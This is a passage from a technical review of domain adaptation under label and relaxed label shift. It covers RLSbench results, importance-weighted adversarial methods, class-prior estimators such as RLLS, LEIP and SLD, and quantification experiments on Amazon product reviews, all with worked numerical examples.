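| Healthy patients classified correctly | 97.7% | 65.5% |
| Ill patients classified correctly | 97.7% | 99.98% |
| Overall accuracy on the target | 97.7% | 69.0% |

The model was already correct, and adapting it made it wrongly flag a third of the healthy patients as sick. Real networks have many features and layers, but the same error can occur in them. Domain-adversarial training causes a related error by pushing the target's overall feature distribution toward the source's.

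Noisy Student avoids both problems because it does not match features or averages. Its first labels come from a source-trained model, and most of them are correct if that model does well on the dominant class. This is probably why Noisy Student degraded less, though FixMatch also learns from its own labels and still degraded. Unlike Noisy Student, FixMatch updates its labels continuously as it trains, so an early bias towards the wrong classes can grow.

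SENTRY's result is the most surprising, since it had the best scores on the reversed Office-Home and DomainNet tasks. Its training encourages evenly spread predictions, which barely lowers the per-class accuracy used for those tasks. RLSbench instead counts every target example equally. If one class makes up 70% of a ten-class target, a model that spreads its predictions evenly can be right at most 40% of the time. SENTRY does not make its predictions fully even, but any push in that direction lowers accuracy when one class dominates.

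The choice of baseline also affects whether a method appears to help. When Garg and colleagues rank the methods by average accuracy on images, SENTRY is worse than the source-only classifier trained with augmentation (68.94 in the table) but better than the one trained without it. A paper that compared SENTRY only with the weaker baseline would have reported an improvement.

The ranking also changes with the type of data. On images, DANN and CDANN both beat source-only training on average, and CORAL comes last. On the two tabular datasets, all four adversarial methods fall below source-only training, and PseudoLabel is the only uncorrected method above it. On the text dataset, where average accuracies range from roughly 86% to 94%, only DANN falls below source-only training. One text dataset and two tabular ones are too few to tell how much of this is due to the type of data and how much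 to the particular datasets. Still, a method's results on images are a poor guide to its performance on patient records.

### IW-DANN and IW-CDANN

Like SENTRY, the suite's IW-DANN and IW-CDANN ("IW" for importance-weighted) were designed with changing priors in mind. Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues proposed them in 2020 in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*. They also extended a 2019 theorem by Zhao and colleagues, on the errors that feature matching makes unavoidable when class priors differ, from two classes to any number and from DANN to CDANN.

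To remedy this, they match the target with a reweighted source. Suppose again that 30% of source patients and 10% of target patients are ill. If each ill source patient counts 0.33 times and each healthy one 1.29 times, 10% of the weighted source is also ill. The source and target can then have the same overall distribution of features without any healthy patient having to resemble an ill one.

The method has to estimate these weights from unlabelled target data, which it does during training:

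1. Start with a weight of 1 for every class.
2. Over one pass through the data, record the classifier's confusion matrix C on the source and its average predictions μ on the target.
3. Find the weights w that bring Cw closest to μ, allowing no negative weights and requiring the implied target priors to sum to 1.
4. Take the average of the old and new weights, and use it for the next pass.

Step 3 is essentially BBSE with constraints, but IW-DANN assumes only that the network can learn features that look the same for each class in source and target. Tachet des Combes and colleagues call this generalized label shift. It is a much weaker assumption than requiring the inputs themselves to match, since a photograph and a sketch of a kettle have few pixels in common but might have similar features.

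The method's weakness is that each half depends on the other. The weight estimates are right only once the features of each class match, but training pushes the features towards the right match only if the weights are right, so both can converge to a wrong answer. Tachet des Combes and colleagues acknowledge this. They prove that the estimate is stable once training has converged, but not that it converges to the true weights.

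In their own tests it worked well. On 100 tasks made from the MNIST and USPS digits with various class mixes, IW-DANN beat DANN every time, by 6.55% on average, and IW-CDANN beat CDANN 94 times, by 2.25%. They also made larger shifts by keeping only 30% of the source images for the first half of the classes:

| Method | Digits | VisDA | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 83.24 | 52.85 | 76.17 | 51.83 |
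| IW-DANN | 92.54 | 60.18 | 82.60 | 57.61 |
| IW-DANN with the true weights | 94.46 | 62.10 | 84.41 | 60.87 |
| CDANN | 88.23 | 60.19 | 81.62 | 56.25 |
| IW-CDANN | 93.22 | 65.83 | 83.88 | 61.24 |
| IW-CDANN with the true weights | 94.81 | 66.85 | 85.47 | 63.73 |

Very little of this carried over to RLSbench. In Garg and colleagues' image rankings, IW-DANN is just below plain DANN, and IW-CDANN is just above plain CDANN. Both weighted versions rank above the plain ones on text and tables, but on tables the weighted versions still do worse than no adaptation.

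Garg and colleagues' explanation is that importance weights lose their effect in large networks. Weighting makes mistakes on some training examples count more than mistakes on others. A small model that cannot fit all its training examples has to make some mistakes, and the weights affect which ones. A large network can fit nearly every example whatever its weight, so after enough training few mistakes remain to be weighted, and the classifier ends up much the same as it would have without weights.

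This explanation is convincing for the part of training that teaches the network to classify source examples, but IW-DANN's gains came mainly from the adversarial part, where a second network tries to tell source from target. Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested the two parts separately on the digits with reduced source classes, using the true weights. Weighting only the classification part raised DANN's score from 83.24 to 84.52, while weighting only the adversarial part raised it to 94.41. The second network should not be able to fit every example if the features overlap as intended, so its weights should keep their effect. The explanation fits CDANN somewhat better, because weighting only the classification part raised its score from 88.23 to 91.01. However, the original method gives the source classes equal weight in that part instead of using the estimated target priors, contrary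 to Garg and colleagues' description.

The size of the shift may matter more. Tachet des Combes and colleagues measure the distance between two class mixes by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when they are identical. None of their 100 digit tasks exceeded 0.1, and keeping 30% of the images in five of ten equal classes gives about 0.04. If one class makes up 80% of an RLSbench target and nine others share the rest equally, the divergence from an even source is about 0.28. The true weights in the digit test were about 2.2 for the reduced classes and 0.65 for the others. In the RLSbench example they are 8 for one class and 0.22 for the rest, so most of the weighted source data that the method matches to the target comes from a single class, and a poor estimate of that class's weight would distort the whole match.

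The two studies also chose their stopping points differently. Tachet des Combes and colleagues reported each method's best target accuracy at any point in training, which requires target labels. They did this to be fair to DANN, whose accuracy on the reduced digits peaked after a few passes and then fell, while IW-DANN's kept rising. This probably narrowed the gap between the two methods, and cannot explain why the weights helped so much more in the original tests than in RLSbench.

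## RLSbench: where prior estimates and reweighting helped and where they did harm

When the class mix changed severely, most of RLSbench's uncorrected adaptation methods were less accurate than the source-only classifier, and weighting the source data during training, as IW-DANN does, helped little. Garg and colleagues then tried a correction that leaves the adaptation method unchanged but resamples the data before every training pass and reweights the finished classifier. They report that this often adds 2 to 10 points of accuracy when the class priors change a lot, and changes accuracy by less than half a point when the priors stay the same. Their results for individual datasets are more mixed, with some methods gaining more than 3 points but CDANN losing 5.6 on satellite images.

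### The two-step correction

The two steps are resampling and reweighting. In full, the procedure is:

1. Draw the same number of source examples from every class.
2. Classify the target data with the current model, and draw the same number of target examples from every predicted class.
3. Train the model on these two samples for one epoch (one pass through the data), using any adaptation method.
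4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until training ends.
5. Estimate the target class priors from the trained model's outputs on held-out data.
6. Multiply the model's predicted probabilities by the estimated priors, and rescale them to sum to 1.

Balancing the source keeps the model from favouring classes that were common in the training data. It also simplifies the last step, which then needs only the target priors. But balancing needs enough different examples of every class. If one class has 20 images and another has 2,000, training uses each image of the small class 100 times as often, and the model may memorise it.

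Pseudo-balancing the target is meant to keep the adaptation method from treating a change in the class mix as a change in the inputs. It relies on the model's predictions, which don't have to be very accurate. In the earlier disease example, 10% of target patients are ill and the test has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. Half of the patients who test positive are ill, as are about 1% of those who test negative. A sample drawn equally from the two groups is therefore about 26% ill, which is well short of a balanced source's 50% but closer to it than the original 10%. On the new scanner, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, the sample is about 32% ill.

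The step is riskier when a class is missing from the target. Suppose a ten-class target has 1,000 images, including 800 dogs and no ships. The model recognises 700 of the dogs and mistakes 5 others for ships. If it draws 100 images per predicted class, and those 5 dogs are the only predicted ships, each of them is drawn 20 times on average, compared with at most 1/7 of a time for each correctly recognised dog. Each error then counts at least 140 times as much as a correctly recognised dog, and a self-training method may learn these errors.

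The benefit is easiest to see in the earlier example where BN-adapt failed. There the scanner was unchanged, 10% of target patients were ill and recentring moved the cut-off into the middle of the healthy group. If BN-adapt computes its average on a pseudo-balanced sample instead, the cut-off barely moves:

| | Cut-off | Overall accuracy on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 0 | 97.7% |
| BN-adapt | −0.80 | 69.0% |
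| BN-adapt with a pseudo-balanced target | −0.07 | 97.0% |
| The same, reweighted with the true priors | 0.20 | 98.7% |
| Source-only, reweighted with the true priors | 0.27 | 98.8% |

Resampling recovers nearly all of the lost performance, and reweighting then improves it slightly by accounting for how rare the disease is. Adaptation could not have helped because the images had not changed.

Estimating the priors with the adapted classifier requires an assumption like IW-DANN's, that the classifier's error rates stay the same even if the inputs of each class change. Methods that match features try to make this true but are not guaranteed to succeed, and self-training can change the errors on the target without changing those on the source.

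IW-DANN estimates the priors during training, so a bad estimate can distort what the network learns. Here the estimate comes after training. A bad one can still ruin the reweighted predictions, but it doesn't change the trained model, and a user who distrusts the estimate can skip the reweighting.

### How accurate the prior estimates were

Garg and colleagues score prior estimates by their summed absolute error, the total gap between estimated and true shares across all classes, which ranges from 0 to 2. In the example with the new scanner, the corrected estimate was 1.9% ill when the truth was 10%. The healthy share was wrong by the same amount, so the summed error is about 0.16. The raw count of 11.5% has an error of 0.03. Small errors add up when there are many classes. If each of Office-Home's 65 classes is off by half a percentage point, the total is 0.33.

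RLSbench compared RLLS, the regularised confusion-matrix estimator, with MLLS, the maximum-likelihood estimator, and with the raw average of the predicted probabilities. On images, RLLS usually estimated the priors better from an adapted classifier than from a source-only one. On tabular data it did so when the prior shift was severe, and on text it did not. This is some evidence that adaptation can make a classifier's error rates carry over from source to target, at least on images, although a classifier that makes fewer errors overall also tends to give better estimates.

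The raw average was more accurate than RLLS or MLLS when the priors had barely changed, and less accurate when they had changed a lot. This can happen, for example, when a classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 on source data but its sensitivity falls to 0.85 on the target, because the correction still uses the source figures.

| True share of ill patients | Raw count | Corrected estimate |
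|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 46.9% |
| 30% | 32.5% | 28.1% |
| 10% | 17.5% | 9.4% |

When half of the patients are ill, missed cases and false alarms nearly cancel out, and the correction makes the estimate slightly worse. As the disease becomes rarer, false alarms outnumber missed cases and the raw count becomes less accurate. The correction removes most of this added error, but whether it helps also depends on which errors changed. With the new scanner in the first worked example, the raw count was the better estimate even when only 10% of patients were ill.

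The same reversal occurs under ordinary label shift, where the class-conditional distributions do not change. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* compares estimators in this setting on CIFAR-10. The scores below are mean squared errors of the class weights, in thousandths, for a classifier without recalibration. "Mild" and "severe" are the weakest and strongest of the three shifts in the paper's main comparison.

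| Labelled source examples held out | Prior shift | Raw count | RLLS | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | mild | 1.41 | 3.38 | 3.01 |
| 4,000 | mild | 1.29 | 0.83 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 | severe | 53.2 | 6.07 | 19.6 |
| 4,000 | severe | 49.6 | 2.60 | 10.4 |

When the shift is mild, the correction improves the estimate with 4,000 held-out examples, but with 1,000 it adds more error from noise than it removes from bias. The raw average may therefore do well on RLSbench at mild shift partly because there is too little held-out data, and not only because the error rates no longer apply.

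Choosing an estimator is therefore circular, because the better choice depends on how far the priors have moved, which is what the estimator is meant to measure. Outside information can help, for instance when a hospital knows from laboratory reports that an epidemic has started and so has a reason to correct the raw count.

### Gains and losses by dataset

The appendix of RLSbench gives accuracy for each dataset, averaged over all levels of prior shift. The figures below show some of the largest disagreements between datasets. For the source-only classifier, the correction is reweighting alone.

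| Dataset | Method | Uncorrected | Corrected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | BN-adapt | 85.7 | 89.3 | +3.6 |
| MIMIC (hospital readmissions) | CDANN | 56.7 | 59.9 | +3.2 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | Source-only | 86.8 | 89.1 | +2.3 |
| VisDA (renderings and real images) | Source-only | 53.4 | 52.1 | −1.3 |
| Office-Home (objects in several styles) | Source-only | 59.4 | 57.9 | −1.5 |
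| DomainNet (objects in several styles) | Source-only | 50.5 | 48.2 | −2.3 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | CDANN | 60.8 | 55.2 | −5.6 |

In a table caption, Garg and colleagues write that the steps seem to help on all datasets. This may be a fair description of the general tendency across methods, but it is wrong for the four losses above. A source-only classifier on DomainNet, for example, lost more than 2 points on average when reweighted.

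The three source-only losses occurred where the inputs change most, from photographs to sketches or from renderings to real images. This fits the main text, where Garg and colleagues note that reweighting can slightly hurt source-only training, BN-adapt and TENT when the priors change little or not at all, but not on datasets with milder input changes, such as Camelyon and the ImageNet subtypes. With severe prior shifts, they found that reweighting usually helped all three methods.

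Reweighting can even amplify an error that the new style introduced. Suppose a classifier trained on photographs mistakes 5% of kettles for mugs and 5% of mugs for kettles. On clip art, it still mistakes 5% of mugs for kettles but now mistakes 40% of kettles for mugs. Both sets of images are half kettles and half mugs, so the class priors have not changed.

The classifier labels 67.5% of the images as mugs. The estimator assumes that errors are rare, as they were on photographs, so it treats nearly all of the surplus as real:

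estimated share of mugs = (0.675 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) ≈ 0.69

Reweighting then multiplies the probability of "mug" by 1.39 and that of "kettle" by 0.61. The classifier now labels an image a kettle only if its original kettle probability is at least 0.69, instead of 0.50. It already missed too many kettles, and the correction makes it miss more.

Office-Home is also difficult because it has 65 classes. The estimator has to fill a confusion matrix of 65 × 65 = 4,225 entries from a limited number of held-out images, so most kinds of mistake will occur once or not at all. Some of the loss on Office-Home probably comes from noise, as in the CIFAR-10 comparison with 1,000 examples.

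Neither explanation fully accounts for CDANN's loss on FMoW, where the classifier was adapted and the images differ only by year and region. Pseudo-balancing may have given too much weight to wrong labels, though this is an inference from how the method works. FMoW has 62 classes of building and land use, some much rarer than others. Suppose a class makes up 0.5% of the images, and the model correctly labels 60% of them but also assigns 1% of all other images to that class. Only 23% of the images assigned to the class would then belong to it, yet pseudo-balancing would still give it the same share of the training sample as every other class. CDANN would be especially vulnerable to these errors because it matches features in combination with the predicted classes.

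A second possibility is that balancing removed useful information. In FMoW, the original source and target have similar, uneven class mixes, so at the mildest levels of shift, a model that learned the source's mix already has roughly the right priors. Balancing discards those priors, and the estimator then has to recover them from noisy predictions. This would matter less at the severe levels, where the source's mix is a poor guide to the target's.

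The gains on Camelyon and CivilComments are easier to explain. On Camelyon, BN-adapt can correct for differences in staining and scanning, and resampling limits the error from a change in the share of tumour slides. In CivilComments, the comments come from different articles but are in the same language, so a classifier's error rates may carry over well enough for reweighting to work. Both datasets have only two classes, so there are few error rates to estimate.

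For researchers with little computing power, Garg and colleagues suggest a smaller benchmark of CIFAR10, Entity13, Living17, VisDA and Retiring Adults, which they consider enough to capture the main findings and failures. This subset has no text datasets and omits FMoW, Office-Home and DomainNet, where three of the four losses above occurred. A new correction could pass on the five datasets and still do serious harm on satellite images. Garg and colleagues also suggest using only the original priors and α = 1.0 and 0.3. The paper reports no results for α below 0.5, so 0.3 may be a slip for 3.0.

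### The best combinations

No method was best on every dataset, but Garg and colleagues recommend FixMatch with both steps for images, CDANN with both steps for tabular data, and a reweighted source-only classifier for text.

On RLSbench's image datasets, most of the improvement over the source-only classifier came from FixMatch itself. The source-only classifier averaged 68.9, and uncorrected FixMatch averaged 73.4. Reweighting raised FixMatch's average to 74.1, and adding resampling did not raise it further.

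An average over all five levels of shift can hide a benefit at the severe ones, but the average improvement of about 0.7 points limits how large that benefit could be. The changes in accuracy at the five levels add up to about 3.5 points, so the gain at the most severe level could be larger than that only if the correction lost accuracy at other levels. Someone who expects a severe shift should look at the results for that level before deciding to leave out resampling.

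The classifier recommended for text, source-only with reweighting, did not have the highest average. It averaged 89.1 on CivilComments, while reweighted PseudoLabel averaged 89.3. The gap is too small to establish that PseudoLabel is better, particularly on a single dataset. The source-only classifier is still a sensible choice because it is simpler and needs no training on target data.

The strongest evidence for the correction comes from CDANN on tabular data. CDANN alone did worse than source-only training on the two tabular datasets, but adding the correction made it the best method overall. Garg and colleagues recommend the corrected version.

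But the absolute scores remain poor. On MIMIC, corrected CDANN averaged 59.9% on a task with two classes. Consider a rule that ignores the patient's records and predicts the more common class for everyone. If the classes start out equally common, the printed formula for drawing new priors gives this rule an expected accuracy of:

| α | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 3 | 71% |
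| 1 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
| Average | 71% |

With the true priors and well-calibrated probabilities, reweighting should do at least as well as this rule, because it would predict the common class unless the records gave good reason not to. A score of 59.9% suggests that the prior estimates or the probabilities were far off, or that the draws were milder than the formula implies. Under the milder variant in which every parameter equals α, the rule would still average about 66%. A hospital that already knew which outcome was more common might therefore get higher accuracy by always predicting that outcome than by using the corrected classifier. The rule would be useless for finding individual patients at risk, so overall accuracy is a poor way to judge such a classifier.

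*AdapTable* (2024), which introduces a test-time adaptation method for tabular data, identifies two problems that could explain such results. Predicted probabilities on shifted tables are often poorly calibrated, and confident mistakes distort the estimate of the class priors. AdapTable therefore adjusts the confidence of each prediction before it corrects for the class mix. It also uses previous batches to estimate the priors of the next, which works if the class mix changes gradually but could give a poor estimate after a sudden change.

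### LEIP

Some newer estimators have improved on RLLS and maximum likelihood, but under conditions that leave out the main difficulty of RLSbench. LEIP, which *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* introduced, is an example. It builds up its estimate one case at a time:

1. Set aside the most confident target predictions and use their class mix as a first estimate of the priors.
2. Take the remaining case with the highest confidence, reweight its probabilities with the current estimate and record the most likely class.
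3. Add this class to the count, which slightly changes the estimate, and go on to the next case.
4. When no cases remain, reweight all the target predictions with the resulting estimate and count the classes again.

LEIP counts only the most likely class for each case, which makes it less dependent on calibration than maximum likelihood.

LEIP's first step uses a share of the target predictions equal to the classifier's lowest recall for any class on held-out source data, where recall is the share of a class's examples that the classifier recognises. If the lowest recall is 80%, LEIP starts with the most confident 80% of target predictions. Under label shift, overall accuracy would then be at least 80% whatever the class mix, so most of these predictions should be correct.

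The argument fails if the class-conditional distributions change. Suppose recall for kettles drops from 80% on photographs to 60% on clip art, and kettles dominate the target. At least a quarter of LEIP's first 80% could then be wrong in the worst case, and every later estimate would build on those errors. LEIP may work well under smaller changes, but its experiments do not test this.

The experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10 and change only the class mix, with 50 random draws for each level of shift. With either of two recalibration methods that correct each class separately, LEIP had a lower error than maximum likelihood in all 36 comparisons. On CIFAR-10 with 2,500 held-out examples and the better of these methods, LEIP's error under severe shift was 0.78 thousandths, against 0.89 for maximum likelihood and 4.07 for RLLS. Under mild shift, the errors were 0.35, 1.03 and 1.26 thousandths,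 in the same order.

Despite its advantage elsewhere, LEIP did worse than maximum likelihood in all nine comparisons on MNIST when the classifier was recalibrated with a single temperature for all classes. On the same dataset, with mild shift and 500 or 1,500 held-out examples, the raw count had a lower error than every corrected estimate, including LEIP's.

LEIP's levels of shift are also hard to compare with RLSbench's, because the two define α differently. LEIP's experiments give each of the ten classes a Dirichlet parameter of α, whereas RLSbench's printed formula divides α among the classes. For ten equally common classes, α = 0.1 in LEIP is as severe a shift as α = 1 in RLSbench, and α = 10 in LEIP would correspond to α = 100 in RLSbench.

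Better prior estimates did not reliably produce better classifiers. At α = 0.1, reweighting raised overall accuracy slightly but sharply lowered average recall across the classes. Under milder shift, accuracy hardly changed. Recall fell because reweighting favours common classes over rare ones, as in the earlier bell-curve example. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* concludes that current methods for adapting classifiers to new priors are not consistently effective, and leaves relaxed label shift to future work.

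### Later tests away from RLSbench

Other methods published since RLSbench were evaluated on their own tests, so they are hard to compare with Garg and colleagues' combinations. *Theory-inspired Label Shift Adaptation via Aligned Distribution Mixture* (2024) adds its ADM framework to existing estimators. On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of MLLS by 0.8 to 3.3 points in all eight simulated prior shifts. The paper also uses MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, USPS and CIFAR-100, again with artificial changes in the class mix. The gains are consistent, but they come from a setting where the estimator's main assumption holds.

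*When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) comes closer to RLSbench. It tests corrections for generalized label shift on Office-31, Office-Home and VisDA, where image style changes too. But it creates the prior shift by removing images from some source classes, whereas RLSbench resamples the target and leaves the source unchanged. A method that does well when some classes have few training examples may not be the best when one class dominates the target.

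*Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) adopts Garg and colleagues' definition of relaxed label shift. It introduces VRLS, a prior estimator for when several clients train a model together without pooling their data. The experiments simulate a change in p(x|y) by lightly altering the test images. The paper considers using CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble the CIFAR-10 test set, but rejects it because its visible differences may be too large for a small ε.

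That decision shows that researchers can agree on the inequality that defines relaxed label shift and still disagree about which datasets satisfy it. Garg and colleagues count the step from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 as a limited change. CIFAR-10.1 is related to CIFAR-10 in much the same way, yet here it may not qualify. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* itself acknowledges that relaxed label shift lacks robust validation in practical settings.

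Its main experiments, which change only the class mix, also suggest that the true weights do not always help. On CIFAR-10 split among five clients, training with weights estimated by VRLS raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 56.4%, and the true weights gave 57.9%. For one client, however, the true weights gave 35.1%, while ordinary training without weights gave 50.1%. The size of this gap is uncertain because results varied a lot between runs and ordinary training ran for twice as many iterations.

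A more fundamental alternative is to model what changed within each class. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) does this with an additional recorded variable z, such as a patient's age group. The chance of illness within each age group may change, but patients of the same age and disease status must still look the same:

p_s(x | y, z) = p_t(x | y, z)

This allows p(x|y) to change through the mix of cases within each class. If a disease that mostly affected the old begins to affect the young, X-rays of ill patients will look different because more of them show young lungs, even if overall prevalence stays the same. Ordinary label-shift estimators cannot represent this change because they adjust only the number of ill patients, not their ages.

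In the paper's synthetic tests, its model and SEES, another method that allows for this kind of change, did better than a BBSE-based correction and MLLS. Its model performed similarly whether or not the overall class priors also changed. These tests favour the model, since the artificial data follow its assumption exactly. The model could help with the change in patients' ages that Garg and colleagues describe in the COVID-19 epidemic, if the hospital records age. A new scanner would break the model's assumption, because it changes the images of patients of the same age with the same disease.

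## Product reviews: prevalence estimators under several kinds of shift

RLSbench compared prior estimators mainly as a step towards better classification, on datasets whose source and target already differed in uncontrolled ways. González and colleagues scored the prevalence estimates themselves and chose exactly what changed between the two. Such tests are unusual. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that researchers have tested most estimators under label shift and paid much less attention to other shifts.

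### The reviews and the six estimators

The data are Amazon reviews of books and electronics. In most of the experiments, González and colleagues labeled reviews with four or five stars positive and those with one or two negative, and dropped those with three. They also dropped reviews shorter than 200 characters and any that no user had marked as useful. Each source set has 5,000 reviews and each target sample has 500. They drew 50 target samples for every setting and repeated each experiment with 10 different source sets.

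The classifier is a logistic regression on weighted word counts. It ignores any word that appears fewer than three times in the source set, so a classifier trained on electronics reviews has no weight for a book-review word like "unputdownable".

Six estimators use this classifier's outputs:

- CC is the raw count of positive predictions.
- PCC averages the predicted probabilities.
- ACC is the two-class confusion-matrix estimator.
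- PACC applies the same correction to the averaged probabilities.
- DyS takes the classifier's scores for positive and negative source reviews, and looks for the mixture of the two that best matches the scores in the target.
- SLD is the maximum-likelihood estimator.

The measure is the absolute error in the estimated share of positive reviews, averaged over samples. An error of 0.10 means the estimate is off by 10 percentage points on average. RLSbench sums the error over both classes, so its figure would be twice as large.

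### The kinds of shift

| What changes in the reviews | Name in the paper | Class priors | Class-conditional distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positive reviews | prior probability shift | change | stay fixed |
| Mix of books and electronics | global pure covariate shift | stay fixed | change |
| Both of the above | global mixed covariate shift | change | change |
| Number of positive book reviews only | local covariate shift | change | change for positive reviews |
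| Star rating needed to count as positive | concept shift | change | change |

The mixed and local shifts are closest to relaxed label shift, though the paper does not limit how much the class-conditional distributions can change.

The word "covariate" is slightly misleading for the mixed case. Covariate shift requires p(y|x) to stay fixed, but González and colleagues changed the prevalence by drawing more or fewer positive reviews within each product category, which changes the probability that a lukewarm book review is positive. The experiment therefore combines ordinary label shift within each category with a change in the mix of categories, which suits estimators built for label shift better than true covariate shift would.

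### When only the priors change

Under label shift, the results matched the theory's predictions. SLD's mean error was never above 0.049, even when nearly all the source reviews were negative and all the target reviews positive. The raw count was off by more than 0.7 at the same extremes, and PCC by about 0.55.

ACC was less stable than the other corrected estimators. Its worst errors came from source sets with only 2% of one class. Each set has 5,000 reviews, which leaves 100 examples for learning that class and measuring the classifier's error rate on it. In 46 of ACC's 100 worst cases, the true and false positive rates were less than 0.05 apart. The formula divides by that difference, so a small error in the raw count became a large one in the estimate.

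### When the products change too

In the largest change in products, a classifier was trained only on electronics reviews and applied only to book reviews, or the reverse. The errors below are for the classifier trained on electronics and applied to books.

| Positive share, source → target | CC | ACC | PCC | PACC | DyS | SLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 50% | 0.107 | 0.147 | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.142 | 0.200 |
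| 25% → 75% | 0.340 | 0.267 | 0.351 | 0.253 | 0.290 | 0.207 |
| 50% → 25% | 0.029 | 0.069 | 0.085 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.133 |

With prevalence fixed at 50%, the ranking under label shift reverses, so SLD has the largest error and PCC the smallest. When prevalence also rises from 25% to 75%, SLD is best and PCC worst, although SLD's error of 0.207 is still too large for most purposes.

González and colleagues conclude that estimators designed for label shift, especially SLD, do best when products and prevalence both change. In the last row, however, where prevalence fell from 50% to 25%, SLD was off by 0.133 and the raw count by only 0.029.

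It is not the only exception. The paper's tables contain 12 cases with a complete swap and a change in prevalence, and SLD was best in five of them. PACC was best in three, the raw count in two, and ACC and DyS in one each. Averaging over all the complete swaps gives:

| Estimator | Prevalence fixed (6 cases) | Prevalence changed (12 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.071 | 0.178 |
| ACC | 0.099 | 0.146 |
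| PCC | 0.053 | 0.200 |
| PACC | 0.088 | 0.136 |
| DyS | 0.131 | 0.157 |
| SLD | 0.141 | 0.144 |

PACC performs slightly better than SLD when prevalence changes and clearly better when it doesn't, so it would have been the safer choice for someone who expected a complete swap but did not know whether prevalence had changed.

The paper's conclusion holds up much better for partial changes in the product mix. When the share of books rose by 50 percentage points and prevalence went from 25% to 75%, SLD's error was only 0.029, compared with 0.215 for PCC. With prevalence fixed at 50%, SLD's error rose steeply near the end of the range, from 0.071 when the share of books rose by 80 points to 0.110 at 90 points and 0.200 at 100. The 90-point figure averages two settings, one of which had 10% books in the source. A few hundred source reviews of the new product may therefore prevent much of the error,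 though the paper does not report the two settings separately.

### How two biases cancel

The raw count succeeded in the last row of the first table by luck, and the published errors show roughly how. When source and target had the same product mix and the source was half positive, the raw count was off by 0.077 at a target prevalence of 25% and by 0.068 at 75%. A raw count normally overestimates a rare class and underestimates a common one. If nearly all of the errors went in those directions, the classifier recognised about 86% of positive reviews and mislabelled about 15% of negative ones as positive.

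The same calculation for electronics to books gives a false positive rate of about 14%, almost unchanged, but a true positive rate of only 65%. The classifier seems to have missed a lot of the praise that people write about books. These rates reproduce the pattern in the published errors:

| True positive share of the target | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count, reconstructed | 27% | 39% | 52% |
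| Corrected with the old error rates | 17% | 34% | 52% |
| Published error of CC | 0.029 | 0.107 | 0.231 |
| Published error of ACC | 0.069 | 0.147 | 0.225 |

When 25% of the reviews are positive, the positive reviews that the classifier misses make up about 9% of the sample and the negative reviews it wrongly flags make up about 11%, so the errors nearly cancel. The correction subtracts the false positives but assumes that the classifier still finds 86% of the positives, so the estimate ends up too low. The same thing happened in the scanner example at the start.

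Nobody could rely on this in advance. When the shift ran from books to electronics instead, with the same fall in prevalence, the raw count was off by 0.194 and SLD by 0.124. That classifier appears to have over-predicted the positive class on electronics reviews, so both biases pushed the estimate up.

### Why averaged probabilities work when prevalence is fixed

PCC had the smallest error in all six complete swaps with fixed prevalence. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, explains why averaging probabilities should work under covariate shift, and why simpler counts should not. If p(y|x) is the same in source and target, the target prevalence is the average of the source probabilities over the target inputs:

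p_t(y = 1) = average of p_s(y = 1 | x) over the target

This needs no correction, but it does need the full probabilities. Tasche calls covariate shift "fragile" because it may no longer hold once a classifier reduces its inputs to a yes or no. The flagged cases may include more clear ones in the target and more borderline ones in the source, so a flagged case is more likely to be positive in the target. Label shift still holds after this reduction, so confusion-matrix estimators can work with yes-or-no outputs.

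Tasche illustrates the problem with a single measurement. In the source, 30% of cases are positive, and the measurement is normally distributed within each class, with a mean of 1.5 for positive cases, a mean of 0 for negative ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. In the target, the measurement is normally distributed overall, with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.2, and p(y|x) is unchanged. The classifier in this example flags every case above 1.31, where the probability of being positive reaches 50%.

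| Method | Estimated target prevalence |
|---|---|
| Averaging the probabilities (exact here) | 76% |
| Raw count | 84% |
| Source share of positives among flagged and unflagged cases, applied to the target | 63% |
| Confusion-matrix correction | 155% |

Tasche shows that the third method misses the true value at every cut-off, even though it looks like the natural equivalent of the confusion-matrix correction for covariate shift. The confusion-matrix correction gives an impossible estimate because it uses the source's error rates, so the higher measurements raise the estimated share of positive cases.

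Averaging requires well-calibrated probabilities, and the probabilities may be poor for inputs that were rare in the source. Tasche's main theorem also requires that every kind of input in the target be possible in the source. A complete swap of products comes close to breaking this condition, and the classifier makes the problem worse by ignoring words it did not see in training. This may be why PCC still had an error of 0.065 when its assumptions were supposed to hold.

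Whether to average or correct therefore depends on which kind of shift has occurred. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves that a perfect method for estimating prevalence under shift could be used to calibrate a classifier on the target, and vice versa. Recalibrating first does not avoid this problem, because without target labels it requires the same kind of assumption about what has changed.

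### When one subgroup grows

In the next experiment, González and colleagues started with a source that was half positive, where two thirds of the positive reviews were about books. They varied prevalence in the target from 25% to 75% by adding or removing positive book reviews, and left the other three groups unchanged. At 25% no positive book reviews remained, and at 75% they made up 89% of positive reviews.

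The corrected estimators did worse than under label shift with the same change in prevalence, and CC and PCC did better. An example shows how. Suppose the classifier recognises 90% of positive book reviews but only 60% of positive electronics reviews, which were rarer in its training data, and wrongly flags 15% of negative reviews of either kind. On the source it recognises 80% of positive reviews on average. If the true prevalence in the target is 25%, the estimates are:

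| | Positives mixed as in the source | Positives all about electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 31% | 26% |
| Corrected estimate | 25% | 17% |

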